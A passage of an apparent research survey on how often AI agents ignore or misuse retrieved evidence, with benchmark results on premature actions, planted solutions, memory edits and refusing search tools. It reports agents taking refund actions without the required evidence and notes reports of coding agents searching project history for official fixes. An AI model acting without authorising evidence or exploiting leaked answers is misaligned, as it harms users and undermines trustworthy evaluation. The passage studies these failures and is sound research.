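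*How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?* (2026) reports the most relevant experiment. The researchers inserted a line that gave a coding agent the right location in a program, and compared it with a misleading line of the same length. Patching worked well enough to trace the line's effect in three Qwen3 models but not in two Gemma models. The researchers then disabled the ten most important attention heads (components that move information between words). In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the agent's first action went to the right location less often, with a drop 17 percentage points larger than when random heads were disabled, and the agent could still make tool calls. In the 4-billion-parameter model, disabling the ten heads weakened the preference for the right location but did not change the action. In the smallest model, the heads that carried the information were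 also needed to make any tool call, so the experiment could not separate use of the evidence from the ability to act.

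## Checking recorded runs for evidence that was seen but not used

All the tests described so far need new runs, and most need an environment that the tester can edit. Developers already have logs of past runs, often thousands of them, and can search them easily. A single log cannot prove that a decision depended on an observation, but searching the logs can identify runs where the agent never received the evidence, or received it and may not have used it.

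Suppose again that an agent may refund a charge only if the charge is eligible. A tester can put four questions to the log:

| Question | A refund run that fails the check |
|---|---|
| Did the agent fetch the evidence before acting? | It pays without looking up the charge. |
| Did the needed value appear in any result the agent received? | It looks up the charge, but the harness cuts off the record before the line on eligibility. |
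| Does the action match the agent's own judgement of the result? | It writes that the record does not show eligibility, and pays. |
| Does later reasoning refer back to the result? | It receives the eligibility record and never mentions it again. |

A check like this can flag a run in which the agent used the evidence or had good reason to set it aside (a false positive). It can also pass a run in which the agent would have done the same thing whatever the evidence showed (a false negative).

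### Was the evidence fetched before the action?

This check must identify exactly what the agent fetched. In the refund example by Lin and colleagues, the agent looks up charge C1 instead of C2. If both are for $49.99, a text search of the log would find the right amount and pass the run.

SafeActBench, a benchmark by Lin and colleagues, avoids this mistake with an *Evidence Ledger*. Each entry ties a fact to the tool call that produced it and to the item it describes, so the ledger lists $49.99 as the amount of C1 and leaves the amount of C2 unknown. The same rule applies to the results of the agent's own actions. If a refund returns the identifier R42, a later message that needs that refund's identifier must use R42, not the identifier of another refund.

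For every action a that changes something outside the conversation, the benchmark has a list of requirements, R(a), which the agent never sees. The action has support only if the agent met all of them first:

Supported(a) ⇔ every requirement r in R(a) was established before a

An ordinary program checks this from the log, without using a language model as a judge. Agents may gather the evidence in any order and by any valid route.

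The benchmark has 656 cases from six areas, including customer service, healthcare administration and smart-home control. Lin and colleagues tested five models, each in two harnesses. In 131 cases, the agent should take exactly one action, after six or seven specified lookups on average. In the runs where agents attempted an action, they did so before completing the lookups 37.0% to 66.9% of the time, depending on the model and harness. When agents completed the lookups first, they succeeded in at least 93.2% of runs for nine of the ten model-harness pairs, and in 83.3% for the tenth. Another 175 cases require the agent to investigate and then take no action. Agents stopped before finishing the investigation in 21.7% to 62.9% of those runs.

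The rate of premature action doesn't distinguish an agent that skipped one lookup from one that skipped them all. It also leaves out runs without any action, so it can fall without the agent becoming more careful. GLM-5.2 acted too early in 66% of the single-action cases in one harness and 29% in the other. But it took no action in 1% of cases in the first harness and 37% in the second, and its overall failure rate was nearly the same in both.

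The high success rate after complete lookups does not show that the agents used what they found. The action is correct in all 131 cases, so an agent that did every lookup and then acted regardless of the results would also succeed if it filled in the details correctly. Only a wrong detail would show that it had ignored the results. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol had all the evidence required to submit a bibliography but did not use it. A tool result gave the identifier as "cites_filtered_v3", but the agent submitted "cset_filtered_61".

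Lin and colleagues therefore made one decisive record unavailable in 43 of the single-action cases and reran three pairings of model and harness. The agents acted 37 to 45 percentage points less often than with the record, so the record influenced many decisions. But they still acted in 46.5% to 53.5% of runs, 66 runs in total, and by the ledger's rule none of those actions had support. In 65 of the 66 runs, the agent had called the tool that should have supplied the record, so a check for the right tool call alone would have passed them.

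Calling the tool does not prove that an agent noticed the gap, because it might have asked the tool about something else. Lin and colleagues then gave the agents the relevant tool responses directly, with the record still missing. Out of 43 cases, the number in which the agent acted fell from 23 to 18 for DeepSeek-V4, from 20 to 14 for GLM-5.2 and from 23 to 13 for Qwen3.8, though only the last drop was clearly larger than chance. A general warning that missing evidence does not imply safety had almost no effect. The number fell most, to 6, 10 and 6 respectively, when the person making the request asserted that someone had already checked the missing record and found it satisfactory. An assertion that the tools did not confirm apparently made the agents more cautious than the missing record alone did.

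Many of the same agents judge an action well when someone else collects the evidence. On 100 single-action cases, three pairings received the full evidence and a proposed action, and correctly judged whether the action was permitted 95% to 99% of the time. They completed only 28% to 52% of the same cases when they had to investigate and act themselves. Part of this gap comes from having to construct the action. In a smaller comparison that supplied the proposed action in both settings, the gap was mostly 5 to 13 percentage points, and in one pairing it was reversed.

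Human reviewers checked the program's verdicts on 300 actions. Of the 150 actions it had marked as supported, 3 lacked support, and of the 150 it had marked as unsupported, 2 had it. The program therefore reliably detects whether the evidence the benchmark requires was present. If the benchmark requires an unnecessary lookup, though, the program will wrongly mark actions taken without it as unsupported. A more serious weakness is that the program will pass an agent that retrieves all the evidence and ignores it.

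Lin and colleagues also gave agents their own ledger. Before submitting an action, the agent had to name the open questions, look up answers and cite the lookups that supported each condition. Success on the single-action cases rose from 60% to 66% for Claude Opus 5, from 53% to 74% for GPT-5.6 and from 59% to 79% for Qwen3.8, but fell from 32% to 28% for GLM-5.2. On workflows with several branching actions, success fell for three of the four models. Making agents cite their evidence can evidently help with a single decision but hinder a longer task.

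### Did the needed value reach the agent?

An agent can call the right tool and still not receive the value it needs. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* traces values from the tool's computation to the agent's final answer. The agents in the study answer 158 multiple-choice questions about quantities such as pH by running PHREEQC, a program that simulates chemical reactions in water. PHREEQC writes its results to a report that can exceed 800,000 characters. One harness pastes the report into the model's input, shortened if necessary, and another saves it to a file and returns a table of contents. An agent can also have PHREEQC write selected quantities to a second file, with more digits than the report.

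PHREEQC always produces the same output from the same input, so the researchers could rerun all 11,007 simulations in the logs. For the 137 questions with numerical answers, they then calculated three rates:

- *Build* is the share of runs in which one of the agent's simulations produced the right value.
- *Exposure* is the share of those runs in which the value also appeared in a result the agent received.
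- *Closure* is the share of runs with exposure in which the agent chose the right option.

Accuracy is the product of the three, plus any correct answers that agents gave without seeing the value.

| Model | How the report arrives | Build | Exposure | Closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | pasted in | 73.7% | 96.0% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | saved to a file | 80.0% | 91.2% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | pasted in | 65.0% | 96.6% | 95.3% |
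| GPT-5.2 | saved to a file | 62.5% | 90.7% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | pasted in | 52.6% | 98.6% | 94.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | saved to a file | 54.5% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | saved to a file | 86.9% | 98.9% | 98.0% |

For GPT-5.2, the product is about 60% with the report pasted in and 47% with the report in a file. The agent ran the right simulation almost equally often in both conditions, and most of the difference arose after the simulator had computed the right value.

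In the logged runs where the report was in a file, the three GPT models never opened it 42% to 60% of the time and mostly read their own file instead. The options for one pH question included 2.750 and 2.751. The report gave the correct answer, 2.751, but GPT-5.1 read 2.75065 in its own file, cut off the last digits and answered 2.750. On questions like this, where rounding gave the right option and cutting off digits gave a wrong one, GPT-5.2 chose the wrong option in 26 of 35 runs, GPT-5.1 in 19 of 27 and Sonnet in only 1 of 35.

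Final accuracy can hide this problem. GPT-5.4 also left the report unopened in 42% of runs, but its overall accuracy was about the same in both conditions because it ran the right simulation more often when the report was in a file.

If an agent gives the right number but that number appeared in nothing it received, this is strong evidence that its answer didn't depend on what it retrieved. It must have guessed the number, remembered it or picked the nearest option. An unopened report is much weaker evidence, since the same value may be in another file. Sonnet skipped the report in about a tenth of its runs and still answered correctly almost every time it saw the value.

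An agent can use the evidence it saw and still answer wrongly. GPT-5.1, for example, used the number in its own file but copied it incorrectly. Labelling every such run "evidence ignored" would suggest the wrong fix.

The search can make errors because it matches digits without checking which quantity they describe. For example, a search for a pH of 2.751 could match the same digits on a line about another quantity, and the audit would then wrongly record that the agent had seen the pH. The researchers read 58 runs by hand and agreed with the automatic labels in 52. The main results also held on the 93 questions whose correct value occurs only once in the reference report.

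Even if an agent actually saw a value and then answered correctly, that doesn't prove it used the value. Inferring that it did is fairly safe for PHREEQC, because no model scored above 46.2% without the simulator. The same inference would fail on the tendon question, where an agent can see the data but answer from memory.

### Does the action match the agent's own judgement?

When an agent says what it thinks of a result, the tester can compare that opinion with its next action. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* does this with a search tool that stops working. The agent answers questions from HotpotQA and has eight actions to search, look up words and answer. When the tool fails, it returns an unrelated paragraph. After each result, the researchers copy the conversation and ask the agent in the copy whether the result was useful or useless. The agent never sees this exchange in the real run,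 so it cannot affect its behaviour there.

Every model whose judgements the researchers recorded called 97% to 100% of the failing tool's results useless, but five of the seven agents tested hardly ever stopped searching because of it. After judging five results in a row useless, Qwen3-8B answered only 1 of 292 questions, and the larger Qwen3-32B answered 19 of 284. In one run, Claude Haiku 4.5 called every result irrelevant and recalled a fact that would have helped it answer, but kept searching until it had no actions left.

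Continuing after a useless result can be sensible, because the next query may work or the tool may recover. The researchers tested whether continuing was worthwhile by forcing agents to answer after five useless results. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right on 114 of the 284 questions where this happened, but had answered only one of them when free to continue. The smaller models were right in 15% to 17% of cases when they answered at that point and in at most 7% when they continued. This comparison favours stopping partly because agents can answer some HotpotQA questions from memory. Agents given the basic prompt also weren't told how many actions they had or that an unanswered question counted as wrong.

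A simple statistic for this behaviour turns out to be misleading. Let h be the probability that an agent answers after a given number of consecutive failed results. An agent that takes account of failures should be more likely to answer after many of them, so the researchers had planned to use an *integration index*:

I = h(4 or 5 failures) − h(1 or 2 failures)

A simulated agent that always answered on its sixth action, regardless of the results, scored +0.50 on the index. If the tool fails from the start, this agent reaches its sixth action after five failures, so it never answers after one or two failures and often answers after five. A simulated agent that did count its useless results, and answered after five in a row, scored only +0.44. The index therefore does not separate the effect of accumulated failures from the effect of the number of actions taken.

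The remedy is to compare runs at the same step:

Δ = P(answer, if all results so far were judged useless) − P(answer, if only the recent ones were)

In the second case, the latest result was useless but an earlier one was not. The agent that watches the clock scores 0 on this measure, and the agent that counts useless results scores +0.38. In a real model, Qwen3-32B, the integration index rose from 0.01 to 0.32 when the prompt said it had eight actions, which would suggest that it had started to weigh the evidence, but its Δ was 0.00. With a limit of sixteen actions, it answered about a step later and made 46% more tool calls without becoming more accurate.

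Without any such prompt, Δ was slightly negative for all four open models, between −0.02 and −0.11. An agent that has found something useful has a good reason to answer, so a negative Δ alone doesn't show that the models ignored the failures. A statistical model that separates the effects of useful and useless results gives clearer evidence. In that analysis, each further useless result changed the three smaller models' probability of answering by only −0.02 to −0.01.

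The same study tried several ways of getting agents to act on their judgements. Writing the stopping rule into the prompt worked only partly and only for some models. Smaller models that were shown a running count of their useless results did not use it to decide when to stop. The only method that made every model's stopping match its judgements was having the harness remove the search tools after five useless results in a row. With this change, success rose by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points for the four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5, averaged over conditions in which the tool worked, failed or recovered. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent whose stopping partly followed the evidence without help.

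An ordinary log doesn't include answers to an extra question asked in a copy of the conversation, so a tester must rely on the judgements the agent happened to write. In the four open models, these written judgements agreed with the separately recorded ones at 87% to 96% of decision points. But some models seldom write any. Qwen2.5-7B wrote five "useless" judgements in a row on only 15 questions, while the separate questioning found five in a row on 122. Judgements can also be too unreliable to use. Search-R1, a model trained to search, called 89% of the results useless even when the tool was working.

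A mismatch between an agent's judgement and its action can be a false positive when the agent has a reason to try again. False negatives are harder to avoid, because the check measures only whether the agent acts consistently with its own judgement. If an agent believes a doctored search result without any doubt and repeats it, its action matches its judgement, so the check can't detect the over-reliance.

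### Does later reasoning refer back to the evidence?

The most ambitious check is to look for a link between each result and something the agent wrote afterwards. Ríos-García and colleagues ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains. In some domains, the agent carries out a known procedure, such as a molecular simulation. In others, it must form and test hypotheses, for example to identify the metal ions in a solution. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b, released in 2024 and 2025.

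For a sample of runs with written reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements and so on. It then drew arrows between connected steps, quoting the text that supported each arrow. Suppose an agent adds hydrochloric acid to a solution and sees a white precipitate. If it writes that silver may be present, an arrow runs from the evidence to that hypothesis. If it adds the next reagent without comment, no arrow runs from the evidence.

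Software searched the resulting graphs for patterns. In 68% of runs, the agent gathered some evidence that connected to nothing later. The rate was 82% in tasks with a known procedure, 66% in tasks that involved planning the synthesis of a molecule, and 60% in tasks that required hypotheses. In 26% of runs, the agent revised a hypothesis because evidence had refuted it, and in 7% it used several independent tests to evaluate one hypothesis.

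The 68% seems to be the share of runs in which the pattern appears at least once, so a long run can count because of a single unmentioned result. The figure does not mean that agents ignored 68% of their evidence, or that evidence made no difference in 68% of runs.

The labelling rules also produce false positives. They required every tool output to count as evidence, even a routine message that a file now exists. They also allowed arrows from evidence to a hypothesis, a judgement or a commitment, but not to a test. If an agent reads the identifier of a crystal structure in a database and types it into its next command, the command depends on the result, but the labeller could not draw an arrow between them. Both problems probably arise most often in procedural tasks, which may help explain why the rate is highest there.

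Other links may be missing because the labeller was told to leave out any it was unsure of. It also worked through each run in overlapping sections of 20 messages, so it could easily miss a reference to a much earlier result.

The opposite error occurs when an agent discusses a result and then disregards it. In Zhang and Li's tendon experiment, Opus 5.5 wrote that PECAM1 was missing from the file and answered PECAM1 anyway. The graph would contain an arrow from the evidence to that remark, so the evidence would count as used.

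Ríos-García and colleagues compared the model's labels with human labels on 25 runs and found 95.7% agreement, slightly more than the 92.6% between two people. This shows that the model applied the rules much as a person would. The comparison does not test whether a missing arrow means that the evidence had no effect, because the human labellers followed the same rules.

The paper's figures also vary. Its appendix reports unused evidence in 88% of runs for both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, and revision after refutation in only 4% and 1%, respectively. If the three models contributed equally to the sample, gpt-oss-120b's revision rate would have to be about 73% for the overall rate to be 26%. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that the models reason in similar ways. The figures support the claim that visible gaps are common, but they don't establish a precise rate.

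In the same paper, Ríos-García and colleagues started new runs with steps copied from earlier ones, repeating the tool calls so that the results were genuine. When the task was to identify ions or work out molecular structures, starting with nearly all the steps of a failed run cut success to 12% or less. Starting with nearly all the steps of a successful run raised it sharply, but one or two successful steps did not help. The agents therefore depended heavily on something in the copied steps, but these contained the earlier agent's reasoning as well as its observations, so the experiment cannot show which of the two the new agent followed.

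### From a flagged run to an experiment

The PHREEQC logs are an example of how a simple check can lead to a targeted experiment. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* identified runs in which the agent had seen the right value but answered wrongly, then looked up which file the value had come from. Whenever a GPT model had chosen an option by cutting off digits, it had read the number in its own file and never in the report.

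The agents might have made errors because they rounded badly or because they read a file with more digits than they needed. The researchers tested these explanations by adding one of two instructions. One explained how to round and told the agent not to cut off digits. The other named the report as the authoritative source and warned against answering from the other files.

| Instruction | GPT-5.2: report unopened | GPT-5.2: closure | GPT-5.1: report unopened | GPT-5.1: closure |
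|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 57.0% | 83.5% | 48.7% | 89.3% |
| how to round | 55.1% | 81.5% | 45.9% | 81.8% |
| which file to read | 0.0% | 98.8% | 1.6% | 99.2% |

The advice on rounding did not help, but naming the file almost eliminated wrong answers after exposure. The instruction that named the file also gave a reason to avoid the others, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the name and the reason. Even with this instruction, GPT-5.1 was about five points less accurate than with the report pasted in.

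Agents in these full runs could still have chosen different simulations. To rule this out, the researchers stopped 131 logged runs of GPT-5.2 at the first successful simulation. They then continued each run from that point three times with the report pasted in and three times with the table of contents. Accuracy was 71.2% with the pasted report and 61.8% with the table of contents, a difference of 9.4 points (95% interval 4.6 to 14.5). Because the simulation was identical in both conditions, the difference shows that how the agent received the result affected its answer.

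These experiments changed how the agent received the value but not the value itself, so they don't show whether the agent would have followed a different value. A tester could check this with a flip, changing the pH from 2.751 to 2.748, another of the options. The tester would have to alter both files, because the log shows that some agents read only their own.

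## How often agents ignore what they retrieve

No single figure describes how often agents ignore what they retrieve, because studies differ in what agents could ignore and in which runs they count. For example, Engländer and colleagues planted complete solutions where agents could find them. On one benchmark, GLM-4.7 used the solution in 50% of all runs, but in about a fifth of the runs it never came across the solution. In the runs where it did, it used the solution 63% of the time and ignored it 37% of the time. Counting all runs would raise the apparent rate of ignoring it to 50%.

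Other researchers have studied different kinds of evidence. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered the notes agents keep from earlier tasks. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) gave agents a search tool that could report finding nothing. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) had agents look for a hidden fault in an artificial gene network. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) changed a computer environment so that an agent's usual approach no longer worked.

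| Study | Agents | Change or plant | What counts as neglect | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engländer and colleagues | gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7, fine-tuned Command A Reasoning | a complete solution to the task | no command refers to the solution | runs where the solution appeared | 37–54% on Terminal-Bench, 82–89% on SWE-Bench, over 93% on AppWorld |
| Zhang and Li | three Claude models | data reversed to support another answer | agent keeps the original answer | runs on reversed data | 30% |
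| Lin and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5.2, Qwen3.8 | a decisive record withheld | agent acts anyway | completed runs without the record | 46.5–53.5% |
| Ríos-García and colleagues | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gpt-oss-120b | none | some result connects to nothing later | runs with labelled reasoning | 68% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 13 models, four memory systems | stored lessons garbled or replaced | success rate hardly changes | no such rate | Claude Sonnet 4.6 on HotpotQA: 53 before, 47–56 after |
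| Chandradevan and colleagues | seven agents | search tool refuses | agent does not answer "unknown" | questions the index cannot answer | 0–9% for Qwen3, 20–66% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 95–99% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Search-R1 |
| Gogleva and colleagues | seven models | none | wrong diagnosis | sessions with evidence against a rival diagnosis | 70% |
| Singh and colleagues | seven models | usual approach stops working | agent recognises the change but keeps its approach | runs where it recognised the change | 4% for GPT-5.5, 41% for Grok 4.20 |

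Averaging these figures would be a mistake because they measure different things. The 68% includes any run with at least one unused result, while the 30% includes only cases where the agent kept an answer that the data contradicted. Zhang and Li's evidence-grounded accuracy, 41% for the same agents, is a third measure. The silent recoveries in *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* are a fourth, and they can occur without the agent ignoring what it retrieved.

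### Planted solutions

Engländer and colleagues used three benchmarks: Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks such as system administration), SWE-Bench Verified (fixing reported problems in real software) and AppWorld. On the first two, they put the solution in the agent's working folder as a file called solution.sh. On AppWorld, agents could get the solution by running the documented command mentioned earlier. Agents attempted each task ten times.

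*Discovery@k* is the probability that the solution appears in the agent's context in at least one of k attempts at a task. *Interaction@k* is the probability that the agent refers to the solution in a command, for example to open or run it, in at least one of k attempts. If c of the n attempts at a task include such a command, then

interaction@k = average over tasks of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)]

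where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random include no interaction. Discovery@k uses the same formula, with c counting the attempts in which the solution appeared. If an agent used the solution in three of ten attempts at a task, interaction@1 for that task is 30% and interaction@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%.

The table shows the range across gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and a version of Command A Reasoning that Engländer and colleagues fine-tuned on terminal tasks. The last column is each model's interaction@1 divided by its discovery@1.

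| Benchmark | Discovery@1 | Interaction@1 | Interaction where the solution appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% | 46–63% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% | 11–18% |
| AppWorld | 91–100% | 0.3–6% | 0.3–7% |

Engländer and colleagues conclude that in most runs, agents ignore the solutions they discover, even with the best settings. On two of the three benchmarks, every model did so in the great majority of runs. On the third, Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 46% of the runs where it appeared, but the other two models used it in about 63%, so the conclusion doesn't hold for them there.

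An agent that sees solution.sh in a folder listing has seen only a clue that an answer exists, so ignoring the file is not quite the same as ignoring an answer. But a clearer file name did not make the agent use the file more often. On SWE-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used a file called SOLUTION.sh in 8.4% of runs and one called SOLUTION_TO_THIS_SPECIFIC_TASK_READ_THIS_FIRST.md in 7.0%.

The same agent often ignored the solution in one attempt at a task and used it in another. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b's interaction@1 was 37%, but its interaction@10 was 82.5%, so on most tasks it used the solution at least once in ten attempts. Planting the solution raised its success rate by 11.4 percentage points on Terminal-Bench, 2.6 on AppWorld and 1.0 on SWE-Bench.

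### Reasoning effort, tools, prompts and fine-tuning

Engländer and colleagues varied several settings for gpt-oss-120b. Terminus and SWE-agent in the table are two harnesses.

| Setting | Benchmark | Interaction@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort: low, medium, high | Terminal-Bench | 11%, 28%, 37% |
| Reasoning effort: low, medium, high | SWE-Bench | 1%, 5%, 17% |
| Reasoning effort: low, medium, high | AppWorld | 0%, 0%, 0.5% |
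| Prompt: basic, "explore first", "investigate every file" | Terminal-Bench | 23%, 29%, 37% |
| Terminus without and with a file editor | SWE-Bench | 17%, 11% |
| SWE-agent without and with a file editor | SWE-Bench | 16%, 8% |

Among the Terminal-Bench runs where the file appeared, gpt-oss-120b used it in 18% at low reasoning effort and 46% at high effort, so more reasoning did more than help the agent find the file. The prompt that told the agent to investigate every file also gave the best success rate on the original tasks, 44.5% compared with 40% for the basic prompt. When the prompt already asked the agent to explore first, also asking it to be curious added less than one point to interaction@1.

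The editor made agents more successful but less likely to use the planted solution. Agents that did use it did so about as early with the editor (median step 18) as without it (step 15), so the editor seems to prevent agents from using the solution rather than delay them. Engländer and colleagues suspect that agents use a familiar tool instead of examining their surroundings. But an agent that can edit files easily also has less need of the planted solution, and the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

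An experiment on narrow training compared two versions of Command A Reasoning, one fine-tuned on AppWorld tasks and the other on a broader set of terminal tasks. On AppWorld, the narrowly trained model succeeded more often in a single attempt (44% against 35%) but used the planted solution less often (3.7% against 6.3%). Over ten attempts, the broadly trained model solved slightly more tasks and had a higher interaction rate (42% against 27%).

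Training on the same kind of task does not always have this effect. On SWE-Bench, a model fine-tuned on software repairs used the solution in 21.5% of runs, compared with 14.8% for the model trained on terminal tasks, though each model was trained only once. Engländer and colleagues also kept only the shortest successful run of each task for training, which probably favoured runs without detours. The models may have learned not to look around partly because of this selection.

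They then tried three kinds of training meant to make agents use unexpected information, and none raised interaction rates:

- They selected training runs in which the agent's first steps showed curiosity.
- They removed files partway through a run and later restored them, to imitate a changing environment.
- They inserted adversarial turns that the agent had to recover from, without training it to write such turns itself.

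All three taught the model by example, so they don't show whether reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the results of its own attempts, would work better.

### Could ignoring the solution be honest or cautious?

As mentioned earlier, a language model found no run in which an agent rejected the solution as a possible trap. But copying a planted answer could also count as cheating, so an agent that leaves it alone may be behaving well. The language model, GLM-4.7, had classified what the agent wrote and did in the three steps after each sighting of an unused solution. Engländer and colleagues checked 50 of its classifications by hand and found the supporting quotations correct in all of them. These are the results for gpt-oss-120b:

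| After seeing the solution, the agent ... | Terminal-Bench | AppWorld | SWE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| never mentions it | 50.0% | 78.3% | 96.8% |
| mentions it but makes no plan to use it | 44.6% | 21.0% | 0.8% |
| suspects a trap | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| prefers to do the work itself | 4.9% | 0.7% | 2.4% |
| plans to use it but never does | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |

gpt-oss-120b mentioned the solution in half of its Terminal-Bench runs. This contradicts a claim in the paper's discussion, which goes further than this table, that the agent's reasoning does not mention the solution at all. In an AppWorld run, the agent listed "solution" among the available commands, then moved on to the commands for phone contacts.

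gpt-oss-120b could often use the solution when the prompt included it or pointed to it, so inability alone probably doesn't explain why the model ignored the file. It completed 56% of the Terminal-Bench tasks when the file was merely present and 76% when the solution was written into the task prompt. When the prompt told it to look for solution.sh and run it, it did so in 95% of runs and completed 82% of the tasks. A milder intervention, a message asking the agent whether anything it had observed might be relevant, was sent when the file first appeared and raised use of the file from 37% to 53%.

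The model was therefore usually able to use the solution, but this doesn't answer the honesty objection. A user who puts a solution in the prompt, or tells the agent to run it, also gives permission to use it, so the rise from 37% to 95% may reflect permission as well as attention. The agent's reasoning can't settle this either, because a model trained not to copy answers might choose not to use one without explaining why.

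In the original experiment, the standard Terminal-Bench prompt told agents to investigate every file they discovered before starting the task. An agent that left solution.sh unopened was disobeying that instruction, and neither honesty nor caution required it to disobey. Ignoring the solution is easier to defend on AppWorld, where the prompt only told agents to find out which commands were available, and on SWE-Bench, where the prompt set out a series of steps for fixing the problem. This difference in instructions may partly explain why agents ignored the solution much more often on those two benchmarks.

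### Newer models

Engländer and colleagues tested models from 2025, and nobody appears to have published the same test on later ones. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) recounts reports that some newer coding agents exploit answers they can find, by searching a project's history for the official fix. These reports don't contradict the earlier results, because an agent that searches for an answer may still overlook one it did not expect.

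In the closest later test, Singh and colleagues started from command-line tasks that GPT-5.5 could solve, identified something its solution relied on, and changed it. For example, they made the folder where the agent writes its output read-only. The task stayed the same and was still solvable, but the agent had to discover the change. On 140 such tasks, the average success rate of seven models fell from 84% to 53%. GPT-5.5's rate fell from 97% to 75%, and gpt-oss-120b's from 79% to 29%.

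A judge based on GPT-5.5 then labelled how far each run progressed. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 recognised the change about equally often, in 81% and 80% of runs. But GPT-5.5 revised its approach almost every time it recognised the change, in 78% of runs, while Grok 4.20 did so in only 47%.

This is encouraging for newer models, but the test favours GPT-5.5 in one respect, because Singh and colleagues kept only those changed tasks that GPT-5.5 had solved at least once. A read-only folder is also harder to ignore than a planted file, because it makes the agent's command fail, whereas an agent that never opens solution.sh can keep working. GPT-5.5 might therefore adapt well to obstacles and still miss an unexpected opportunity.

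### Lessons stored from earlier tasks

Some agents keep a memory of past tasks and retrieve entries from it when they start a new one. The memory may contain raw experience (records of complete runs) or condensed experience (short lessons a model has drawn from those runs). Zhao and colleagues tested four memory systems to see whether agents use either kind. ExpeL builds its memory in advance. Dynamic Cheatsheet and ReasoningBank update theirs as the agent works, and G-Memory does the same for teams of agents. ReasoningBank stores only lessons.

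The researchers edited each kind of memory separately:

| Edit | Raw runs | Condensed lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | keep the heading, delete the content | keep the heading, delete the content |
| Shuffle | put the steps in random order | not used |
| Corrupt | not used | garble key parts |
| Irrelevant | substitute runs from unrelated tasks | substitute unrelated general statements |
| Filler | not used | substitute meaningless symbols |

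Agents often completed far fewer tasks when researchers altered the records of their past runs. With the memory system G-Memory, Qwen3-235B completed 78.4% of the household tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated home where agents act through text commands. Its success rate fell to 47.8% when the researchers replaced one of G-Memory's two collections of past runs with irrelevant runs, but only to 77.6% when they replaced G-Memory's lessons with symbols. GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 75.4% to 47.0% when they shuffled the steps in one collection.

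Removing ReasoningBank's lessons lowered agents' success on all four groups of web tasks, but replacing them with garbled lessons, irrelevant statements or even symbols mostly worked about as well as keeping the real ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agents benefited from having a block of text where the lessons had been, rather than from what it said.

They propose three causes for the weak effect of lessons:

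1. The lessons are often too vague or don't fit the task. The researchers examined web tasks that an agent completed without lessons but failed with them. In these cases, the lessons had distracted the agent from its goal, led it to rely on wrong assumptions about the website, or encouraged it to stop too early. Distraction was the most common problem for the two Qwen models.
2. Models favour what is happening in the current run. For the Qwen3 models, the researchers estimated how sensitive the output was to each part of the prompt. Sensitivity to the lessons was low throughout the network, and the current run dominated the later layers.
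3. Some tasks require no help. On two sets of questions that combine several facts, Qwen3-32B answered 62% and 48% correctly with its memory intact. Edits to the raw runs changed these scores only to 63–65% and 43–47%, so on these tasks the model hardly depended on raw experience either.

The evidence that agents depend on raw runs is stronger than the evidence that they ignore lessons. In the published example of a corrupted lesson, most of the advice is still readable, including the suggestion to look up an exact name to avoid confusing two people. An agent could follow that lesson almost as well as the original. One of the irrelevant lessons was "Art expresses human creativity and emotion", which any sensible agent would ignore. These edits mostly remove useful advice, and none of the published examples replaces it with clear advice to do something else. Such a replacement would show whether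 agents follow the content of a lesson.

A lesson can also affect an agent's decisions without changing its overall success rate, because it may help on some tasks and harm on others. In one ReasoningBank run, a stored lesson changed the agent's answer to a user who asked about the refund for an order cancelled in 2022. The agent cited the lesson, which advised against opening an order's details when the total is already visible, and reported $2,126.32. Without the lesson, it opened an order and reported $365.42.

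The scoring of that example is also doubtful. The evaluator accepted the second answer, but elsewhere the paper dates the $365.42 order to May 2023, so the user can't have cancelled it in 2022. Errors like this make small differences in success rates harder to trust.

### A search tool that can refuse

Most search tools return their best matches even when none of them contains the answer. Chandradevan and colleagues gave agents 557 questions, 257 from Natural Questions (NQ, questions people typed into Google) and 300 from HotpotQA. They ran each question once with an intact index of Wikipedia passages and once after deleting the passages that could answer it. After the deletion, the tool either returned irrelevant passages as usual or returned a refusal stating that it had found nothing reliable and that the index might lack the information.

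The table covers the questions without an answer in the index. Each cell gives the percentage for NQ and then for HotpotQA.

| Agent | Answers "unknown" after irrelevant passages | Answers "unknown" after a refusal | Right from memory after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15 / 12 | 91 / 97 | 2 / 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21 / 41 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16 / 41 | 34 / 80 | 17 / 4 |
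| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1 / 2 | 2 / 4 | 37 / 30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 / 2 | 3 / 5 | 46 / 43 |
| Search-R1 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 6 / 4 |

With the ordinary tool, agents often made the opposite error of relying on irrelevant passages. In 65% of their wrong answers to these questions, they had copied words from one. When the tool refused instead, there was no passage to copy, and the Qwen models and Haiku gave far fewer wrong answers. But adding a warning that the passages might be irrelevant had almost no effect.

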